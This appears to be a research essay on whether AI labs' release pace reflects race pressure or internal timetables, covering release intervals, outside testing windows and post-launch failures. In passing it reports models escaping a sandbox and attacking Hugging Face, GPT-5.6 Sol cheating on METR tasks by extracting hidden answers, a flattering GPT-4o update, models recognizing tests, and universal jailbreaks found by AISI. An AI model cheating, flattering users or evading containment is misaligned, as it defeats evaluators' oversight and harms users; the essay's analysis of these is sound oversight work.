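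In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down if the prize for leadership is large compared with what every lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is small. Under his main assumptions, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. When one lab almost stops its research, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent.

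OpenAI has slowed down twice in ways that might test these explanations. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after that report. A pause in training reduces releases only after the models already in progress have been released, so rivals had no gap in OpenAI's launches to respond to.

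In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, and on September 28 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had got worse on two important tests, which measured whether it described its actions truthfully and whether it stayed within the task a user had authorized (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*).

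Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day. Two days earlier, 新智元 had reported Mike Krieger saying that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would arrive within weeks, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was taking advantage of a rival's trouble. Any such response would have to appear in later versions. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, so its slowdown affected only the top tier.

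A rule that slowed every lab at once would be a cleaner test. On September 29, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it sets no limit on speed, so it will not provide that test.

### Changes that customers cannot see

Competition and naming inflation both predict fewer unnamed changes, since an unnamed improvement attracts no attention. Iterative deployment predicts the same, though less firmly, because people learn little from a change they don't know about. Better post-training and cheaper updates predict more changes of every kind, including unnamed ones.

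Outsiders can now detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that asks a model for a single token and records the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. If those probabilities shift by more than their normal variation, something has probably changed. The researchers tested 189 models served by ten providers every hour for more than four months. For six of the providers, the average ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 changes per model a year. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing one model hourly would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for two earlier methods.

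A detected change may not be an update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which develops a test that needs only ordinary customer access, lists new training, compression of the weights, and a change to the model's standing instructions among the possible causes. Many of the models in the hourly checks were open-weight models run by hosting companies, so the results reflect those companies' practices more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

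An update can also be unnamed without being secret. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as one that materially changes what users experience without public disclosure. A new safety filter can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o updates of 2024 and 2025 kept the old name but appeared in its release notes, so they were not entirely silent.

### Labs that face the same rivals

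If competition alone set the pace, labs with the same rivals should release at about the same rate. But 新智元 describes different habits at the two leaders. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second (up to September 22), while OpenAI tended to save up its work and launch several models close together. Their policies, product lines or safety problems must account for some of that difference.

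Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is slightly unfair because each is among the other's rivals, so they face different competition. If Anthropic releases faster, OpenAI faces the faster set of rivals and should feel more pressure, yet by most counts OpenAI has the longer intervals between releases. Google and Meta are a better pair to compare because they both compete with these two leaders, but the comparison has to account for their revenue from selling models.

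### What labs would have to disclose

Most of these predictions depend on records that only the labs hold. The following would do most to separate the explanations:

- The planned launch date of each version as it stood three and six months beforehand, with every later change and the reason for it. Only competition predicts that dates will move when a rival launches.
- The day each version passed the lab's own tests, as well as the day it launched. A long wait between them would mean that the lab was able to release sooner and chose not to.
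- The base model behind each version and the training added to it, which would show whether point releases really come from continuous post-training.
- The computing power, staff time and money spent on each version, including candidates that never launched. Zhang and colleagues note that no developer reports how its spending divides between individual versions and the methods, data and base models that carry over to later ones.
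- The tests run on each version, their dates and results, and any tests that the lab dropped or shortened.
- A dated log of every change to the weights, named or not. *Silent Updates* suggests a useful standard, which is that an outsider should be able to start from a model's answer and find the evaluation of the exact version that produced it.
- Serious failures after each release, with the amount of use, so that a popular model does not look worse merely because more people tried it.

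The launch plans are the most sensitive item on the list, since a rival could use them to time its own releases. But labs could publish them after a one-year delay. By then a typical frontier version has lost nearly all its market share, and its launch plan would be of little use to a rival.

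## Do release dates follow rivals or the lab's own timetable?

Labs keep their launch plans private, but outsiders can look for evidence of them in the launch dates. A lab that times its launches around rivals should release at uneven intervals, depending on when its rivals launch, while one with its own timetable should release at fairly even intervals whatever its rivals do.

### Time pacing and event pacing

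Management researchers described both ways of timing change in the 1990s. Gersick (1994), in *Pacing Strategic Change*, followed a start-up that sometimes changed course on set dates and sometimes waited for the right event. Eisenhardt and Brown (1998), in *Time Pacing*, applied the idea of scheduled change to companies in fast-moving markets.

For an AI lab, time pacing would mean releasing a model at regular intervals, such as every two months, with whatever improvements are ready. Event pacing would mean releasing in response to an event, such as a rival's launch, user complaints about the last version, or a government's permission. Of these, only a release prompted by a rival is evidence of race pressure.

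In *The Art of Continuous Change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) compared six computer businesses under invented names. The three with the most successful product ranges replaced their products at predictable intervals: 24 months at Midas, 18 at Titan, and 12 within each product line at Cruising. The other three had no regular interval. Midas once departed from its schedule to release an extra product in response to a competitor, which its managers vowed never to do again. The extra product tied up so many people that the next core product was late, and developers and salespeople struggled to tell the products apart.

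The study supports time pacing less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers judged success partly by whether projects ran on schedule. That measure favors companies with fixed timetables.

### How evenly the labs release

Anthropic's Opus releases look most like they follow a timetable. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the intervals were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. 新智元 gives the same dates as Anthropic for the last three launches. AI Central's *41 Days* gives the shortest interval as 41 days, but Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both came out on a Thursday, so the interval must be a whole number of weeks.

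A simple measure of regularity is

variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

The standard deviation of the intervals between releases, divided by their average, is 0 for a perfectly regular timetable and about 1 if a lab is equally likely to launch on any day. The five Opus intervals average 60.4 days with a standard deviation of 12.3 days, which gives 0.20. Five random intervals would be this even only about once in 430 tries.

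| Series | Intervals | Average (days) | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 5.5 | 5 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus, 4.1 to 5.5 | 6 | 69 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 | 57 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 | 63 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek, V3 to the official V4-Flash | 9 | 65 | 0.64 |
| All Anthropic launches, February 5 to November 9, 2026 | 11 | 25 | 0.64 |

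*Worked out from the release dates. GPT-5.3-Codex stands in for its generation.*

Starting the count at Opus 4.5 makes Anthropic's timing look more regular. Including the 111 days before it raises the variation from 0.20 to 0.34, about the same as OpenAI's over a similar period. Anthropic's launches after Opus 5.5, up to November 9, were all in other lines. Counting every line together makes the company look far less regular, since several fairly regular series can be irregular when combined.

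A lab's releases can also easily be more evenly spaced than random dates, because no lab can release a new flagship the day after the last one. Suppose a lab needs 40 days to prepare each version, then waits for a rival to prompt the release, which takes a random time averaging 20 days. Its intervals would average 60 days with a variation of 0.33, so a lab that always waited for its rivals could look as regular as OpenAI. The Opus intervals since 4.5 are more even than that, but five intervals are too few to rule out waiting for rivals.

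The shortest interval between Opus releases may have had an internal cause. Opus 4.7 had a "chilly" reception, and AI Central suggests that Anthropic hurried out Opus 4.8 for that reason. The chief executive of Cognition, which makes a coding agent, said Opus 4.8 had fixed the wordy code comments and faulty tool use that troubled his team in 4.7. If AI Central is right, the least regular date in the series is a case of event pacing, prompted by a disappointing product rather than a rival's launch.

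### How competition can set a timetable

Competition can also determine the length of a regular release interval. Cruising replaced its products on a regular 12-month schedule, but its managers were considering a nine-month interval to keep up with competitors. If they had adopted it, launches would have been just as regular, and competition would have caused the whole speedup.

Brown and Eisenhardt also suggest that companies can match their pace to their market's, a process they call entrainment, after the way the body's rhythms adjust to day and night. Such a company could repeatedly launch near its rivals without reacting to any one of them, and it might even set the pace that the others follow.

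In the release game that Zhang and colleagues built, rivalry can produce perfectly regular release dates. When releases cost the least, the two firms take strict turns, each releasing every second month, so the intervals between a firm's releases don't vary. Yet both firms decide every month whether to release by looking at how old the other's product is, and a cartel would release less often. From the dates alone, both firms would appear to be following fixed timetables.

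Regular release dates are therefore better evidence of how a lab organizes its work than of why it works so fast. Race pressure would show in the dates only if labs moved their launches when rivals moved theirs.

### The one-week lag

Zhang and colleagues found one sign that releases follow rivals. In about 116 weeks of their marketplace data, up to May 2026, 30 frontier versions arrived, eight of them from Anthropic. The median Anthropic version arrived one week after a rival's frontier release. Anthropic earned more on the marketplace than any other developer in 106 of those weeks, and the researchers argue that it kept its lead by releasing new versions. If Anthropic was responding to rivals, then some of the pressure on OpenAI and Google comes from its responses to their own launches.

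Rivals released the other 22 versions, or one every 5.3 weeks. For a date picked at random, the chance that more than *t* weeks have passed since the last rival release is

*P* = *e*<sup>−22*t*/116</sup>

This falls to one half at 3.7 weeks, so random launches would have had a median lag of 3.7 weeks instead of one.

Eight launches is a small sample, however. About 17 percent of random dates fall within a week after a rival's release, and the chance that at least four of eight random dates would do so is 3 percent. But Zhang and colleagues date some versions only by their first week on the marketplace, so an apparent lag of one week could be almost two. With a two-week window, the chance of at least four rises to 22 percent.

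The result also depends on a strict definition of a rival. If every model in the top quarter for capability counted, rival releases would arrive at a rate of 0.54 a week. Half of all random dates would then fall within nine days of one, and many launches would look like responses by chance.

Launches can also cluster because holidays, conferences or shortages of computing power affect every lab. Measuring the lag in both directions is one way to tell such clustering from following. If rivals launch as soon after Anthropic as Anthropic does after them, neither side is clearly following the other. Zhang and colleagues report the lag in only one direction, but the release dates of the two leaders' strongest models allow a rough check.

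| OpenAI release | Date | Days since Anthropic's last Opus or Fable launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 17 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 (general release) | Jul 9, 2026 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 8 |

OpenAI's launches follow Anthropic's more closely than the reverse. OpenAI's flagship launches came a median of 8 days after Anthropic's last Opus or Fable launch, while random dates in the same period would give about 22. Anthropic's nine Opus and Fable launches came a median of 35 days after OpenAI's last flagship, while random dates would give about 26. Google and other rivals, which this check leaves out, may account for the short lag that Zhang and colleagues found.

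This is still weak evidence that OpenAI reacts to Anthropic, because random dates would produce a median of 8 days or less about one time in twenty. Nearly 200 partners also tried GPT-5.5 before its release. Their testing must have begun before Opus 4.7 came out, seven days ahead of GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's launch could at most have determined the exact release date.

A lab can also follow a timetable and still react quickly to rivals. The intervals between Opus releases have a standard deviation of 12 days, so Anthropic could plan an update every two months and still move each launch by a week in response to competitors. It launched Opus 5.5 on September 22, within hours of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna and 60 days after Opus 5, almost exactly the average interval for the line. Anthropic could have planned a September release and then chosen the day in response to OpenAI.

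### When one lab was far ahead

Race pressure should be weakest when a lab has no close rival. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after its March 2023 release, far longer than any model since. OpenAI released one flagship during that year, GPT-4 Turbo, in November. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in early 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. A lab that releases a flagship every eight weeks will therefore often lose the lead before its next release.

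OpenAI released slowly while it had no close rival, as the competition explanation predicts. But in 2023 it also had no large-scale reasoning training and much less revenue, and either could explain the long wait. Competition doesn't easily explain the later timing either. OpenAI lost its lead in early 2024, yet its releases were still 103 days apart on average that year, and the interval halved only in 2025. Competition could have had a delayed effect while OpenAI built the means to release faster, but then those means matter as much as the rivalry.

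The second-longest lead belonged to OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months, from December 2024 to March 2025. Unlike in 2023, OpenAI did not slow down. It released o3-mini in January and, 27 days later, GPT-4.5, both while o1 still led the index. It did face competition on price, since DeepSeek's R1 came out 11 days before o3-mini and sold for much less than o1. Still, the change from 2023 suggests that by 2025 OpenAI would have released fairly often even without a stronger model to catch.

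### The interruptions of summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30 and that users regained access the next day. Every other lab therefore faced weaker competition from Anthropic for part of June.

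The withdrawal is not a good test of race pressure because the government also restricted access to GPT-5.6. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* observed that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 then became available on the same Thursday, July 9. The wait for permission at least partly explains GPT-5.6's date, although the shared date could easily look like two rivals racing. The withdrawal was also too short to change anything except the launch dates of finished models.

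Anthropic kept to its own timetable despite the government's restrictions. It released Sonnet 5 on the day the government lifted them, and Opus 5 on July 24, 57 days after Opus 4.8.

August was quieter. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, with both leading labs having held models back and OpenAI describing its own slowdown as "pacing". He suggested that, besides safety, the labs might have been trying to keep newcomers out, control their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. Google and DeepSeek still released cheaper models that month, an update to Gemini Flash and the official V4-Pro.

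The Opus interval that included OpenAI's quiet August was 60 days, close to the previous interval of 57 days. If Anthropic timed Opus by OpenAI's releases, the lull should have given it room to wait. This is some of the best evidence for a timetable, though it doesn't quite exclude race pressure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentions rumors that OpenAI would launch its next model, Astra, earlier in the summer. Anthropic may have expected Astra at any moment, and an expected launch can hurry a lab as much as a recent one.

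The rumors were a poor guide to release dates. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes people using numerology to predict Astra's arrival from an OpenAI employee's post. The labs presumably had better information, but a lab that relied on the rumors would have been weeks early.

### The burst of early September

The quiet period ended when four developers released or updated models between September 1 and 3. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google updated their models on Wednesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. If four developers each launched once a month on random days, all four launches would fall within the same three days about once every 34 years. Because there are more than four developers, a cluster of any four is more likely than that, but chance is still a poor explanation.

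Sam Altman partly attributed the 2026 rush to people returning from their summer holidays. If holidays were the main cause, a similar rush should follow every summer. In 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on August 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, in the middle of the holiday season. Neither launched another main model until Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, apart from a coding variant of GPT-5. One earlier year is a small test, but the holidays can't explain much unless they affected the labs differently in 2026.

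Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* better explains the order of events. OpenAI had begun talking about Astra again after a month of pacing itself, which gave its rivals a "familiar window" to get attention before the launch. On this account, competition led rivals to schedule smaller launches just before the large one. A test that measures only how soon a lab launches after a rival would miss this effect.

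The types of model involved make this plausible. According to IT之家, Noah Faro of Farsight told CNBC that most of that week's launches were point releases, while Astra was a new model. A lab can bring forward a small update by a few days much more easily than a new generation. It can also announce a model before everyone has access. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was reaching Business and Pro customers a day after its launch. The burst is good evidence that rivals influence the exact day of some launches, but explaining why a lab's intervals fell from four months to two would take a much larger shift.

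### Labs with the same rivals

Labs that sell to the same customers face many of the same launches, so differences in how quickly they release models must have other causes. Zhang and colleagues took four well-known models and counted the rival models and successors released while each was on sale. They included rivals that were comparable or better and successors that were at least as capable.

| Model | Rival releases | Own successors | Rival releases per successor | Fall in share after a rival release |
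|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 19 | 3.9 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 9 | 7.6 | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 7 | 6.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 10 | 6.3 | 15% |

*The last column is the average fall in revenue share from the four weeks before a rival release to the four weeks after.*

OpenAI released about twice as many successors per rival release as Anthropic, although GPT-4o lost share more slowly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If fear of losing customers alone set the pace, we would expect Anthropic to have the higher rate. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's frequent releases may have kept its losses small, and its total includes its cheaper models.

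Meta is a clearer case. It went about a year without a new frontier model after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, despite facing the same rivals as other labs and having more money than most. Llama 4 had disappointed many users, and Meta replaced much of its AI organization that summer. Competition gave Meta a strong reason to release a new model, but it had none that was good enough. Once Muse Spark was on sale, Meta moved from version 1.1 to 1.3 in 55 days, close to the leaders' pace.

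Google released new Flash versions quickly in the summer of 2026, but its best model took longer. In early September, TechRadar's *Here's another few Flash models* reported that Gemini users were still waiting for an answer to Astra and Fable 5.1. The first Gemini 4 model arrived later that month. Race pressure may have led Google to release the updates it could finish quickly, but it couldn't make a new generation ready on demand.

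DeepSeek has kept roughly the same average pace since 2024, even though its American rivals have sped up. The gaps between its releases are uneven, ranging from 7 to 144 days with a variation of 0.64, so it appears to release models when they are ready. Its steady average also suggests that developers do not automatically speed up when their rivals do. DeepSeek may not have sped up because it has less computing power and because other companies earn money by hosting its open-weight models.

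### Models that labs held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to repair their software. A lab that cared only about staying ahead would have sold its strongest model as soon as it could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

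Anthropic gave up about two months of sales of its best model, Mythos, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during that time. Anthropic still released Opus 4.7 in the same month as GPT-5.5, 70 days after Opus 4.6. Holding Mythos back changed which model customers could buy but had no visible effect on how often Anthropic released one.

OpenAI instead restricted part of a model, Astra. Before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The decision followed a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing. A lab that restricts only the most dangerous capabilities can launch on time when it might otherwise have had to postpone the whole model, so more caution doesn't always mean longer intervals between releases.

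On the day Astra came out, Altman told Axios he suspected that OpenAI's pace would now depend on its progress in alignment and safety, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. The Next Web took this as a promise to release more slowly than OpenAI's technology would allow. It also pointed out that OpenAI had an interest in looking responsible after the Hugging Face attack, since a company that warns about its own products is harder to regulate.

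The following weeks tested that promise. OpenAI hardly slowed its releases across all tiers combined, but it did slow in its top tier. If it had launched GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 instead of holding it back over safety, the new version would have come 25 days after GPT-6 Astra. A launch at the end of October would have come 58 days after GPT-6 Astra. Customers actually waited 75 days for GPT-6.2 Astra.

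OpenAI decided on the delay six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, when a lab following its rivals would have had strong reason to go ahead. This is only one case, but a delay is stronger evidence than an interview because it can cost a lab sales. During this one, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 before OpenAI had a new Astra to sell.

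## Do testing time and release failures look like mature practice?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had got worse on two safety tests. Most software engineers would call it good practice to test every version and hold back any that fails. A lab that does this reliably could release models more often without causing more trouble, while a lab that is rushing would probably skip tests and have more failures after launch.

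### The standard from software engineering

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that has studied software teams since 2014, offers a way to tell race pressure from mature practice. It began with four measures: how often a team deploys changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail, and how quickly the team repairs a failure. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, adds a fifth, the share of deployments that a team makes only because an earlier one caused a problem.

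A team's change fail rate is the share of its changes that require it to step in immediately, usually by restoring the old version or rushing out a fix. The UK Health Security Agency, UKHSA (2025), considers a team good if its rate is below 10 percent and it restores service within an hour. It gives its worst rating to teams with a rate above 20 percent or repairs that take more than four hours.

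DORA has repeatedly found that the teams that deploy most often also tend to have the fewest failures. Harvey recommends making each change as small as possible because small changes are easier to check and to recover from.

However, the finding compares different teams, so it doesn't show that a team becomes more reliable by releasing more often. A well-run team may simply be good at both. The pattern was also weaker at first, with no significant correlation in 2014 between the failure rate and the other three measures (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*). In 2023 DORA narrowed its definition of recovery time, which made that measure fit the others better.

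Harvey thinks the measures suit teams that build large language models, but warns against comparing very different products. The fairest test is therefore to compare each lab with its own past.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

DORA's approach assumes that a team can repair most failures before they do much damage. For a language model, the expected harm from failed releases in a year is roughly

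harm = *n* × *f* × (*h* × *d* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of releases, *f* is the share that fail, *d* is the number of days until repair, *h* is the harm done on each of those days, and *k* is the harm that no repair can reverse.

Suppose a lab goes from 4 releases a year to 12, while cutting its failure rate from 25 to 10 percent and its repair time from 30 days to 4. Users now spend about 5 days a year with a faulty model instead of 30, so the lab has improved on each of these measures. But it now has 1.2 failures a year instead of 1. If each failure is equally likely to cause permanent harm, the expected number of failures that do so has risen by 20 percent.

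For a chatbot that flatters its users, *k* is usually small, but it could be enormous for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but that some harms from AI could be too large or permanent for this to work. Quick repair does little to help with those harms, so the number of bad releases is what matters.

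Testing is also less dependable for AI models than for ordinary software. A payment program runs the same way whether or not an engineer is checking it, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognize tests, so they may behave differently during testing than in normal use.

### How much time outside testers get

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The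 Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Labs rarely publish how long their own staff spend testing a model, but they often disclose how long outside testers had. The blogger miclchen collected these figures with Claude's help in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked them.

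| Model | Launch | Outside testers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | about 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 2026 | Four private companies | 5 weeks |
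| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

*From miclchen, except for GPT-5.6, which is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).*

Testing time had already dropped from months to days by September 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview and OpenAI's flagships were still more than three months apart on average. Short testing windows therefore can't be just a side effect of short release intervals, although competition could have caused both.

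OpenAI's testing windows have not shrunk steadily since then, and the five-week window for GPT-5.6 was its longest in two years. But the US government was restricting access to GPT-5.6 for part of those five weeks, so OpenAI may not have planned to give testers that long. Anthropic's windows were all about a week or less, and the shortest came in 2026.

The comparison is rough because the testers did different jobs, and many releases are missing because nobody disclosed a figure. Still, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Of the releases in the table since o1-preview, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 met that standard.

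Labs work on several versions at once, so they can release monthly and still spend four weeks testing each version. Finding enough testers is harder. Anthropic's releases in 2026 came 25 days apart on average and OpenAI's came 36 days apart, a combined rate of about 25 a year. If one outside team spent three weeks on each release, as METR did on GPT-5, it would need about 74 weeks to test a year's releases from both companies.

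METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports for 2025 but two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The decline is partly due to a change of method, as METR has also been reviewing the labs' own risk assessments and examining how they use AI internally. But most new versions now come out without a METR report.

### What fewer days can mean

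A testing period of a few days could mean that a lab has better tools or that it checks less. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards for many different requests. That search would take about three days on 10,000 GPUs and about a month on 1,000, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

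OpenAI has also automated part of the job of predicting failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI did the following:

1. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who had allowed this use of their data.
2. It had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each one.
3. An automatic grader marked the answers that broke OpenAI's content rules.
4. OpenAI compared the results with those for GPT-5.5 under the same procedure.

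The simulation predicted that answers with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real ones. The simulation is a much more realistic test than a list of invented questions, and a lab can repeat it for every release. But it covers only the last answer in a text conversation, so it would miss a fault that appears after a model has worked alone for hours.

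Labs also do some testing earlier. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, so counting only the days just before launch would leave out part of the testing.

Smaller steps can also reduce new testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to cover the next six months of OpenAI's development by projecting how far capabilities could advance. Several point releases can share one assessment if the projection holds, but a sudden jump in capability would invalidate the projection.

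Some checks still take time. The GPT-4 testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's account of the Financial Times report. miclchen notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

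The Financial Times also described a check that OpenAI had promised but not fully carried out. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune special versions of a model on topics such as biology to find out how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, an omission that automation doesn't explain.

### Which version the testers saw

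A long test is less useful if the lab changes the model afterward. One complaint in the Financial Times report was that OpenAI had testers work on checkpoints from before training ended. OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the final models. It later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

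The record for other models is mixed. METR had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which it received a week before release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a diary of its access in November 2025:

- November 4: METR receives an early checkpoint.
- November 7: It receives a second one.
- November 11: OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final model.
- November 12: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
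- November 14: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected nearly all the published results after November 12, which left about two days before the preliminary report and a week before publication. The early checkpoint still let METR prepare its tests and look for surprises. Anthropic uses early versions in a similar way. The system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a check for deliberate underperformance that used two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one.

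Safeguards can change late as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration before launch, so the public had to rely on OpenAI and the testers it had hired.

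AISI had better access with GPT-5.6. It tested the safeguards over several rounds and could see the reasoning of the system that decides what to block. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI had reported, then launched the model. OpenAI argued that an attacker would have to get past several safeguards, including monitoring and account bans, to cause severe harm. That may be right, but more testing time did not produce a version the testers could no longer break.

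METR also had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but still could not get a reliable measurement. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) obtained 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered none of these figures robust. More days of the same testing would not have settled which figure to use.

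METR still judged, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but cautions against treating the arrangement as formal oversight.

### The clause about rivals

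When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The first models OpenAI launched under the new version were o3 and o4-mini. The framework contains the clearest written link between OpenAI's safety requirements and its competitors, a provision allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

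To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for such a rule is that strict limits on an OpenAI model may prevent little additional harm if anyone can already use a rival's equally capable, unprotected model to plan a cyberattack. The limits could also make OpenAI's model less useful to honest customers. But if each lab can respond to the least careful one, standards could fall everywhere. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could lead to such a decline over time. OpenAI's last condition, that it stay stricter than its rival, would slow the decline, but two labs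 can't both meet that condition against each other.

The clause shows that OpenAI expects rivals to influence its safeguards in some circumstances. It doesn't show that rivals have shortened its tests, since it covers protections against severe harm, not launch dates. If OpenAI ever uses the clause and discloses this as promised, outsiders will have unusually direct evidence of race pressure.

### A fault in the weights

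The best-documented failure of a model update is OpenAI's release of a new GPT-4o version in April 2025. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25. Users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

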